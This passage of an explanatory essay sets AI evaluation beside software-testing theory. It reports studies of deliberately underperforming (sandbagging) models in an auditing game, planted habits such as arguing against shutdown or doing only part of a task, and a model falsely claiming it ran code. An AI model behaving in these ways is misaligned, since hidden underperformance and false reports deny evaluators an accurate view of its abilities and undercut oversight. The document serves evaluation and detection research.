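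Yew was the same small model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to perform better, so it took Yew's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably also exaggerated its probabilities, because the team needed to reach 90 per cent to win.

Fine-tuning exposed Cedar in the second phase, when its scores rose sharply after the team trained it on a single correct answer from a stronger model. The team missed Oak because it ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of it. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

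A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it also raised the scores of some models that had not been underperforming. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions. Several models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. Oak's rise was also misleading, since the password improved its hacking score by only 13 points. The training had apparently added to Oak's ability as well as revealing hidden capability.

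These false alarms are a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a model is sandbagging. Evaluators who only want to know how capable a model is can use the higher score without deciding why the original one was low, so false alarms matter less to them. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models on the task being tested, to remove possible sandbagging, while research on detecting it continues.

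The blue team tried to remove refusals by training the models to comply with harmful requests, but the underperforming models did no better on the tests. Earlier studies had sometimes recovered hidden abilities this way, though often with training material closer to the test. A helpful-only model may therefore still be hiding an ability, even if it never refuses a task.

The outcome also depended heavily on how well the red team hid the underperformance. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two underperforming models and cleared all three honest ones, mainly by reading transcripts. If AISI had stopped there, it might have concluded that reading transcripts was a fairly good method.

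### Detecting behaviour by how quickly a model learns it

Researchers can hide tendencies in a model as well as abilities. A tendency may appear only in unusual circumstances, and a prompt search will miss it if nobody thinks of those circumstances. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to find such tendencies without knowing what triggers them.

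They fine-tune a model on obvious examples of the behaviour they suspect, but allow only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour more easily than one that has to learn it from nothing. The researchers measure this with a ratio:

recovered elicitability = score after limited training ÷ score after full training

A value near 1 means the limited training had almost as much effect as full training, and a value near 0 means it had hardly any. The share of weights that training can change matters, because a model learns nothing if the share is too small, and any model can learn the behaviour if it is too large.

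For their main test, the researchers built five pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a model with a hidden bad habit and a matched control without it. The habits were agreeing with faulty arguments, leaving out obvious risks, doing only part of a task, arguing against being shut down, and recommending tempting short-term fixes. Ten existing methods of attacking a model through its text input failed to distinguish the two models in a pair. With limited training, the model with the hidden habit learned it faster than its control in all five pairs.

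An evaluator of a new model would usually have no matched control, so the researchers also trained each of the five models on all five habits to see whether a model's own habit would stand out. It did for four of them. The exception was the habit of doing only part of a task, which none of the models learned well under limited training, including the one that already had it.

The method also distinguished seven models that other researchers had built from the ordinary model they were based on. This test was more realistic because the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. But it may have been easier than auditing an unfamiliar model, because Kane and colleagues had chosen the seven partly for how clearly they displayed their hidden behaviour.

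The researchers also tested for behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after several rounds of conversation, and limited training distinguished it from two models that do not. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. In one comparison, Qwen3.6's recovered elicitability was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. This agreed with an earlier large automated search for prompts, which had found the false claims about code but neither of the other behaviours.

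Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so it cannot find a problem that nobody has thought of. When it finds a behaviour, it does not show what would trigger that behaviour in use.

### How far success with planted items carries over

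Researchers in both fields need proof that a planted bug or hidden ability is there, because otherwise a failed search could mean either that the search missed it or that there was nothing to find. Bundt and colleagues' injection tool had inputs that triggered most of the bugs it planted, and AISI required each underperforming model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password. But requiring proof excludes some of the hardest cases, such as a bug that no known input triggers or an ability that no known prompt brings out.

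Planted abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones for other reasons too. Greenblatt and colleagues' models could follow a simple rule based on the password, whereas a natural ability might depend on its context in a much more complicated way. The researchers had also trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In the toy exercise, models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked after their main training, though the total was still small.

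Some natural cases could instead be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so the models did not have to work out when or how to do it. A model that decided to sandbag might have to reason about it first, and an evaluator could notice this in what it writes. But such a model might also adapt to the evaluators' methods and resist them, which the planted models did not do.

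Software researchers can check which effect is larger by comparing planted bugs with known real ones. AI researchers have few natural cases for such a comparison. Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a handful of natural elicitation failures. Real faults are scarce even in ordinary machine-learning software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that could reproduce only 52 per cent of the faults in published collections, and reports that nobody had systematically compared mutants with real faults in deep learning.

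The natural behaviours in Gemma and Qwen are useful first tests, but other researchers had already found both by prompting. A method that succeeds on these two models might still miss a behaviour that prompting has never revealed. Bundt and colleagues warn of a similar bias in software, where testing with known bugs can favour methods like the ones that found them.

AI researchers have also planted far fewer items than software engineers usually do. When testers find 40 of 50 planted bugs, the detection rate is reasonably precise, and they measured it on the program they want to judge. AISI's final game had two underperforming models, both made from the same original model. One demonstration was enough to unlock both, but a method that worked on only half of such models would also succeed on both a quarter of the time. To apply the result to a newer, much more capable model, evaluators also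 have to assume that it would respond to training in the same way.

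## Deciding when to stop searching

Testers whose method reliably finds planted bugs can still miss a real one by stopping too early. They often stop because time or money has run out, and a reader can't tell from that how much they left unexplored. An *adequacy criterion* is a rule, preferably chosen in advance, for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient. One example is that the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. Another is METR's rule that evaluators may stop repairing a scaffold once they have dealt with the main causes of failure.

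Testers would ideally stop when their tests can detect enough of the bugs. *Coverage and its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) lists "Can I stop testing?" first among its questions about test suites, but in most important settings nobody can answer it directly. Testers therefore rely on things they can measure, several of which they call "coverage".

### What a coverage figure can mean

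Suppose the engineers testing the lift controller have a fault model of 10,000 possible faults. They inject 2,000 of them. During the campaign, the controller runs 900 of the 1,200 statements in its program. Of the injected faults, 800 have an effect, and the controller handles 792 of those. The engineers could now report any of three figures as their coverage:

- 20 per cent, the share of the fault model that they injected.
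- 75 per cent, the share of the program's statements that the tests exercised.
- 99 per cent, the fault tolerance coverage.

The first two figures measure how thoroughly the engineers searched, and only the last measures how well the controller handles faults. A report that gave only the 99 per cent would leave out the fact that 300 statements never ran.

Injecting only 20 per cent of the faults need not be a problem. If the engineers drew the 2,000 faults at random, the result is a fair estimate for the other 8,000, but it may not be if they chose the faults that were easiest to inject. The unexercised statements are more worrying because they are unlikely to be a random selection. Many probably belong to emergency routines that ordinary journeys never use.

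### Covering statements, branches and conditions

*Structural coverage* is the share of a program's parts that the tests have exercised, and it depends on which parts the testers count. Suppose the controller contains this rule:

release the brake if (journey requested) and (doors closed or maintenance switch on)

| Test | Journey requested | Doors closed | Maintenance switch on | Correct result |
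|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Release |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Release |

*Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every statement, which test 1 does alone. *Branch coverage* requires every decision to come out both true and false, so testers must add test 2, in which the brake stays shut. *Modified condition/decision coverage* also requires them to show that changing each condition alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the request, tests 1 and 3 for the doors, and tests 3 and 4 for the switch. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough here. A rule with ten conditions may need only 11 tests out of 1,024.

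Now suppose the programmer got the maintenance switch backwards, so the program treats "off" as "on". Tests 1 and 2 still give the correct results, and the testers have complete branch coverage. Test 3 exposes the mistake because the brake releases with the doors open.

If the programmer instead forgot that the brake must stay shut when the lift is overloaded, all four tests pass and all three kinds of coverage are complete. The program has no code about overloading for the tests to miss. To find this mistake, the testers have to start from the specification rather than the program.

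Testers also cannot always aim for 100 per cent coverage, because some code may be unreachable by any input. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that nobody can decide in general whether a given piece of code is reachable, and that a precise and efficient way of doing so would solve the problem of verifying software. A tester with 90 per cent coverage may therefore have run all the reachable code, or may still have up to a tenth of the program left to test.

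### The dispute over what coverage predicts

A test cannot expose a mistake in code it never runs, so tests with higher coverage should find more bugs, but earlier studies disagreed about how strong the relationship is. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, noted that many of those studies used small or artificial programs and that some did not account for the number of tests. This number matters because a thousand tests will usually cover more code than ten and also find more bugs, even if the higher coverage contributes little to finding them.

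Inozemtseva and Holmes found a moderate to high correlation between a test suite's coverage and its ability to detect planted mutants when they ignored the number of tests. The correlation was typically low to moderate when they compared only suites of the same size, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. They recommended using coverage to find poorly tested parts of a program, but not as a quality target. Never Work in Theory, a site that reviews software research, concluded that the number of tests accounted for most of the predictive value.

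*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, examined how developers can judge the quality of a single test suite, since they seldom choose between several for one program. Across a large set of open-source projects, statement coverage was the best of the measures compared, including branch coverage, at predicting how many mutants a suite would kill.

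Holmes later wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020). The paper rejects the earlier view that suite size is a confounding variable, an outside factor that affects two things and makes them look connected. Suite size doesn't fit that description well, because testers usually raise coverage by adding tests. Comparing only suites of ten tests each therefore removes much of the difference that coverage could make. Chen and colleagues still adjust for size when they compare adequacy criteria, but as one factor among others.

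Despite the dispute, low coverage is a clear warning because it identifies code the tests could not have checked. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are adequate. In 258 of the comparisons in Just and colleagues' study of real bugs, the test that exposed the bug ran no statement that the other tests had missed. A developer aiming for full statement coverage would have had no reason to write any of those tests.

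### Counting new behaviours like new species

Structural coverage measures what the tests have reached, but a tester deciding whether to stop also wants to know how much they would find by continuing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method for this from ecologists, who estimate from a sample of insects how many species in a forest they have not yet seen. Each test input corresponds to an insect, and each distinct behaviour of the program to a species.

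Suppose a fuzzer sends the lift controller a million random messages. The controller responds in 300 different ways, and 5 of those responses occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next message produces a new response is

responses seen exactly once ÷ messages sent = 5 ÷ 1,000,000,

or 5 in a million. To see why, take one message out of the million at random. There is a 5 in a million chance that its response occurred nowhere else, in which case it would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 999,999. The next message is in almost the same position. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimator, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

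If the fuzzer can detect failures, a failure it has not yet seen counts as a new response. The chance that the next message causes an unseen failure is therefore no higher than the chance that it produces any new response. The 5 in a million is an estimate, so a tester who wants a confidence bound has to allow for error in it.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on a program that reads images. AFL normally displays the time since it last found a new path through the program, but this was a misleading guide to how soon it would find another. At 12 hours, AFL had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier, which might have persuaded a tester to give up. But 447 paths had occurred exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so a new one could be expected about every minute and a half. At 24 hours, AFL had last found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait for the next was about 15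 minutes.

The same counts give an estimate of how many paths the fuzzer could ever find:

total ≈ paths found + (paths seen once)² ÷ (2 × paths seen twice)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, including 447 seen once and 70 seen twice. The estimated total was therefore about 6,370, of which AFL had found 78 per cent. After 24 hours, it had found about 5,100 paths, including 95 seen once and 42 seen twice. The estimated total was then about 5,200, of which AFL had found 98 per cent. Böhme suggests that the tester should probably stop at that point.

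By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, nearly 300 more than after the first day and more than the total estimated at that point. The 12-hour estimate, however, was almost 1,000 higher than the final estimate of 5,408. AFL found no crashes all week, so stopping after a day would have missed none in this case, but a tester should treat the 98 per cent as approximate.

Böhme also stresses that the statistics apply only to what the fuzzer can generate and recognise. AFL makes new inputs by altering files the tester supplies, and it may never produce some kinds of input. If AFL records only which code ran, it will not classify a message that opens the brake at the wrong moment as new when earlier messages ran the same code.

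### Searches that learn from their own results

The Good-Turing estimator assumes that every input comes from one unchanging source. A fuzzer that builds on its earlier successes breaks this assumption. At first, each attempt has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing the four-byte code that the lift controller requires. Once the fuzzer has found the first three bytes, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the code. A long run without finding the code is therefore little evidence of how soon the fuzzer will find it.

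Ten minutes into a run in Böhme's own tests, AFL had covered 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. The formula forecast 71.7 per cent after another five minutes, but AFL reached 83.3 per cent. Most of the other forecasts, particularly later in the run, were within one percentage point.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random testing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk that remains after this kind of adaptive search. An engineer who used them to decide when to stop might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk. The researchers proposed new estimators that account for this adaptation.

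Testers can also make the opposite mistake and stop too late. In the example of the lift messages, each message produced one response, but a single input usually runs many pieces of code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used section and runs about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen only once rises to 1,021. The older estimate divides this number by the 100 inputs and gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one such piece. There are three, so their estimate is 3 per cent. In their experiments with random testing, a tester who used the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

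That error costs money, while the error from adaptive search leaves bugs unfound. One proposed safeguard is to wait until the number of behaviours seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, on the theory that the fuzzer has by then gained most of what it can from its own results. After 24 hours, Böhme's image program was still well short of this point, with 95 behaviours seen once and 42 seen twice, which is consistent with the many paths found later. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to test the rule on artificial programs whose reachable code is known, and on real programs by comparing guided with random fuzzers. They published the plan before they had any results.

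A simpler policy is to stop when discoveries become too rare. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. Testers can apply this rule without statistics, but it would stop a fuzzer that was stuck at a four-byte check and about to get through.

### Giving a model more tokens

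AI evaluators face the same decision within a single task when they choose how many tokens a model may use before they stop it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability or it may have needed more tokens. AISI therefore recommends reporting a *capability curve*, which shows how the success rate changes as the token budget grows. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound.

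*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran on their own private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. The average attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so both AISI and an attacker could afford the extra tokens. Evaluations become expensive mainly because evaluators have to repeat many tasks several times.

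Success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, as they did on AISI's simulated networks. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, the first 5 points after 1 million tokens require another 1 million, but the same gain after 32 million tokens requires another 32 million. Fuzzing often follows a similar pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes earlier studies in which code coverage rose sharply at first and then grew logarithmically. With a curve of this shape, each equal gain takes more searching than the last, but there is no obvious point at which to stop.

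The token budget has a large effect on estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter time horizon than METR's, requiring the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

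A small budget also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first, where newer models improve most. The 32-step attack on a simulated company would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

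### Choosing a budget by cost

Irregular has proposed using the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose each attempt costs $2 on a small budget and 1 in 50 succeeds, so a success costs $100. On a medium budget, attempts cost $10 and 1 in 4 succeeds, so a success costs $40. On a large budget, attempts cost $40 and 2 in 5 succeed, so a success costs $100 again. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

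This is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost a criminal who wants value for money, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a model can do something at all. In the example, the cheapest budget gives a success rate of 25 per cent, although the model can reach 40 per cent. If a task becomes possible only on the large budget, a government or a determined criminal might still pay $100 for it.

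### Curves that level off

Some curves do flatten. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) combined AISI's earlier hacking results with new tests of six models on five other benchmarks. The models could use far more tokens than usual and submit more than one answer. In half of the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain over the largest token budget evaluators normally use.

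| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
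| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of its problems. The figures for the two programming benchmarks are low partly because the usual budgets for those benchmarks are already generous.

To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured the growth at its right-hand end:

growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

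This gives the number of points a tenfold increase in budget would add if the recent trend continued. Anything below 1 point counted as weak growth. By this standard, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench, while all ten models tested on the set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones generally kept improving.

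A few late successes can change the result under this standard. AISI tried each of the 71 hacking tasks five times, making 355 attempts per model. One success in the second half of the budget adds 0.28 points to the score and gives a growth of 0.94, just below the limit, while two successes give 1.87. Two attempts could therefore decide whether one model is judged to be still improving, though the same result for all ten models is harder to dismiss.

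A flat curve can also reflect how the evaluators used the tokens. On HealthBench, longer attempts had stopped helping, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one good answer, meaning one that scored above the median, rose from 50 to 78 per cent. Someone using the model would still have to recognise the good answer among the ten. The researchers therefore treat weak growth as a result of their procedure that a different scaffold or use of the tokens might change.

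McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On four of the five benchmarks, at least 92 per cent of the attempts without feedback ended this way, and a larger budget would have done little to help them. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens, so the budget was still a limit.

### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on finding "minimum informative budgets" by increasing the token budget until a model's *reach* stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Suppose a model's reach is 40% with 5 million tokens, 52% with 10 million, 58% with 20 million and still 58% with 40 million. The minimum informative budget would be about 20 million tokens, and a failure at 2 million would be weak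 evidence about what the model can do.

AISI has not yet settled how to define these budgets. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was enough for one model may be too small for its successor. Evaluators would have to repeat the check for each new model, which reduces the saving. AISI is also trying to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs, much as Böhme forecasts the coverage of a longer fuzzing campaign.

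A curve may also stay flat for a while and then rise. An evaluator who tried the 32-step attack with 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks at any of these budgets, and might have concluded that more tokens made no difference. Counting the steps each model completed would have given some warning of the rise.

Reach is also a slightly awkward measure for supporting a claim that a model cannot do something, because one genuine success refutes the claim without adding to the model's reach. An evaluator could therefore see reach stop rising at a budget where rare single successes were only starting to appear.

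### Searching through prompts

Token budgets determine how long a model works on one task. To find out how a model tends to behave, evaluators must also decide how many prompts to try. In July 2026, the research organisation Transluce published one of the largest such searches, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026). It collected more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 example transcripts. In one pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English-language ethical puzzle in Russian.

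The researchers searched in two ways: they used access to the model's internals to gradually change prompts and bring them closer to producing a chosen behaviour, and they generated and tested many prompts. A second language model judged the replies against a list of yes-or-no questions. Automated searches often exploited gaps in these questions, so people checked samples of the results, and the researchers revised the questions until the judge agreed with the people checking.

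A large search of this kind can find behaviour that a smaller one misses. This search found prompts that make Qwen3.6 falsely claim to have run code. Kane and colleagues saw no such claims with their own test prompts before they fine-tuned the model, so an auditor who had tried only those prompts would have cleared it.

The search found 1,300 patterns, but calculating what share of all patterns that is would require knowing how many exist. It also considered only behaviour that a single prompt can trigger, so it could not find Gemma 3's apparent distress, which takes several rounds of conversation to appear.

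Researchers can measure coverage as a percentage by dividing prompts into categories. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues designed a search called Rainbow Teaming to find prompts that are varied as well as effective. In such a search, evaluators might list ten harmful topics and ten styles of request, then look for a successful prompt for each of the 100 combinations. If they have seriously tried 90 combinations, they have covered 90 per cent of their own list. An eleventh style that nobody thought of does not lower the figure, just as the missing overload check did not lower the lift's structural coverage.

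Another approach is to examine real conversations. OpenAI has used AI systems to look for failures across millions of them. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. With this approach, testers don't have to invent prompts, and they cover common uses well. But it reveals less about the requests of a determined attacker, which may be rare or may not have arrived yet, and it finds failures only after users have encountered them.

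### Why language models have no code coverage

None of these measures has become an accepted counterpart to code coverage. One reason is that a program has parts, such as branches, that testers can count, so two engineers measuring the branch coverage of the same tests should get the same answer. A language model's weights are also countable, but in many models almost every prompt uses nearly all of them, so a single prompt would achieve close to full coverage. Evaluators could instead count the internal units that respond strongly to each prompt, but they would still need to show that activating a unit tests the behaviour they are worried about.

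Evaluators can't measure coverage by counting prompts either. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts just ten tokens long, so any search tries almost none of them. Evaluators have to group similar prompts, but they have no agreed way to do it. Two prompts that differ by one word may seem equivalent to a person and still produce very different replies.

Evaluators could apply Böhme's method to the replies instead. If they drew 10,000 prompts at random from a fixed source and saw 20 behaviours exactly once, the chance of seeing a new behaviour on the next prompt would be about 0.2 per cent. This estimate depends on how finely they divide replies into behaviours, and it applies only to prompts drawn at random from that source, not to prompts chosen by an attacker or by a search that steers towards a particular behaviour.

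Trying a prompt once may not reveal every behaviour it can elicit. Some of the behaviours that Chowdhury and colleagues found appear in only about 1 per cent of replies to the same prompt. An evaluator would have to send such a prompt about 300 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour.

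## What a search that finds nothing supports

The calculation of how many replies an evaluator needs to catch a rare behaviour can also bound how common the behaviour is when a search finds nothing. An evaluator who has read 300 randomly drawn replies without seeing the behaviour can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of replies contain it. Engineers have long used bounds of this kind, but the bounds are weaker than people tend to expect, and most searches for dangerous behaviour do not meet their assumptions.

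### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose the lift controller fails on a fraction *p* of journeys, and testers draw each test journey at random and independently from those the lift will make in service. One journey goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* journeys in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5 per cent fluke:

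(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 journeys without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such campaigns would finish without a failure. To support the same claim with 99 per cent confidence, they would need about 4,600 journeys without a failure.

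The true rate may be far lower than 0.1 per cent, or zero. But a lift that makes 500 journeys a day and fails on 0.1 per cent of them releases its brake wrongly every other day on average, so 3,000 journeys without a failure are far too few to show that the brake is safe. If the testers find a failure and repair it, they must start counting again from zero, because the earlier journeys tested a different program and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

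### A billion hours without a failure

For a system that runs continuously, the formula uses hours instead of journeys. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. Engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or about 342,000 years, to support that figure.

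In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli analyzed a slightly different requirement in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

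Butler and Finelli also considered whether repairing bugs during testing would help. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing faster than real time works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the wait shrinks to about 16 months. But a flight controller already receives ten or more inputs a second, and testers also have to work out whether each output was correct.

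Testing gives diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures show themselves first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also give a formula for an observer who begins with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

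After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. To expect an even chance of another billion, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure. Someone who is confident of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have been nearly as confident before the test began.

The maker's record could justify some of that prior confidence, but not enough. If ten earlier products built by the same method all met the requirement, a similar formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. Combining a good record with a long clean test helps, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the result still falls several orders of magnitude short of what the most demanding applications require.

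Computers have become much cheaper since then, and engineers can simulate far more hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier message. They noted that with very long simulated tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system. For example, an emergency shutdown system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 test demands without a failure, which take three weeks at a minute each. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify software reliability in at least one case, but probably not in every case.

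### Weighting the results of a fault-injection campaign

With fault injection, engineers do not have to wait for faults to occur naturally. If the lift's processor suffers a fault every 10,000 hours and the controller handles 99.9 per cent of faults, an unhandled fault occurs about every 10 million hours. Engineers can support the 99.9 per cent figure with 3,000 injections that cause no failures, whereas waiting for 3,000 natural faults would take 30 million hours. Fault injection covers only the faults in the fault model, and engineers need a separate estimate of how often those faults occur.

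Even a large campaign leaves some uncertainty. In the final Delta-4 tests, 18 of 4,019 effective faults escaped. Arlat and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for coverage of 99.34 to 99.70 per cent, so the share that escapes could be from 0.30 to 0.66 per cent. With that interval, their optimistic prediction that the network would run 2,000 times as long as a single node became a range of 800 to 4,000 times.

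Engineers who draw faults at random in their natural proportions learn little about the rare ones. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996), in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, analyse an alternative. In *stratified sampling*, engineers divide the possible faults into groups, inject some from each, and weight each group's result by how common its faults are in service. For the lift controller, the calculation might look like this:

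| Kind of fault | Share of faults in service | Injected | Not handled | Weighted share not handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit | 90% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.90 × 0.2% = 0.18% |
| Broken sensor | 9% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 × 1% = 0.09% |
| Supply dip | 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 × 10% = 0.10% |

The weighted shares of unhandled faults add up to 0.37 per cent, so coverage is 99.63 per cent. Dividing 112 failures by 3,000 injections without the weights would put the unhandled share at about 3.7 per cent, ten times as high.

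The usual margin of error relies on a bell-curve approximation, which becomes unreliable when there are few failures. When there are none, the margin comes out as zero, as though the engineers had proved the controller perfect. Powell and colleagues examined how well the approximation holds for high-coverage systems and developed a method that doesn't use it.

Suppose none of the 3,000 injections in the table had caused a failure. In the worst case, all the remaining weakness is in handling flipped bits, and the bound on unhandled faults is 0.9 × 3/1,000, or 0.27 per cent. If the engineers had drawn all 3,000 faults at random, the bound would have been 0.1 per cent, but only about 30 of the faults would have been supply dips. *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* (Cukier, Arlat and Powell, 1998) narrows this kind of gap with a method that starts from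 a prior belief about coverage. On two hypothetical systems, the method's estimates were valid and much less cautious than those of the standard methods, though still more cautious than estimates from simple random sampling.

None of this helps if the controller's workload in the test differs from that in service. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson injected faults into a microprocessor and found that the estimated share of undetected errors could vary by more than five percentage points depending on its input. Differences of that size would be far larger than the 0.27 per cent.

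### Ten failed attempts by a model

The same formulas apply when a model attempts a task repeatedly. If a model succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who stops after ten attempts will miss this ability with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With so few attempts, 3/*n* is only a rough guide, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 per cent on the success rate after ten failures. To rule out a 10 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator needs 29 failures in a row.

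An attacker needs only one success and may make far more attempts than the evaluator did, so the evaluator should estimate the attacker's number of attempts before deciding how low the bound has to be.

The mismatch is much larger for a model with many users. If 1,000 random requests produce no dangerous reply, the bound is 0.3 per cent, which still allows 3,000 dangerous replies in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn more from the same 1,000 requests by measuring how likely each one was to produce a dangerous reply. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so a request it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous reply. The paper calls this chance the *elicitation probability*.

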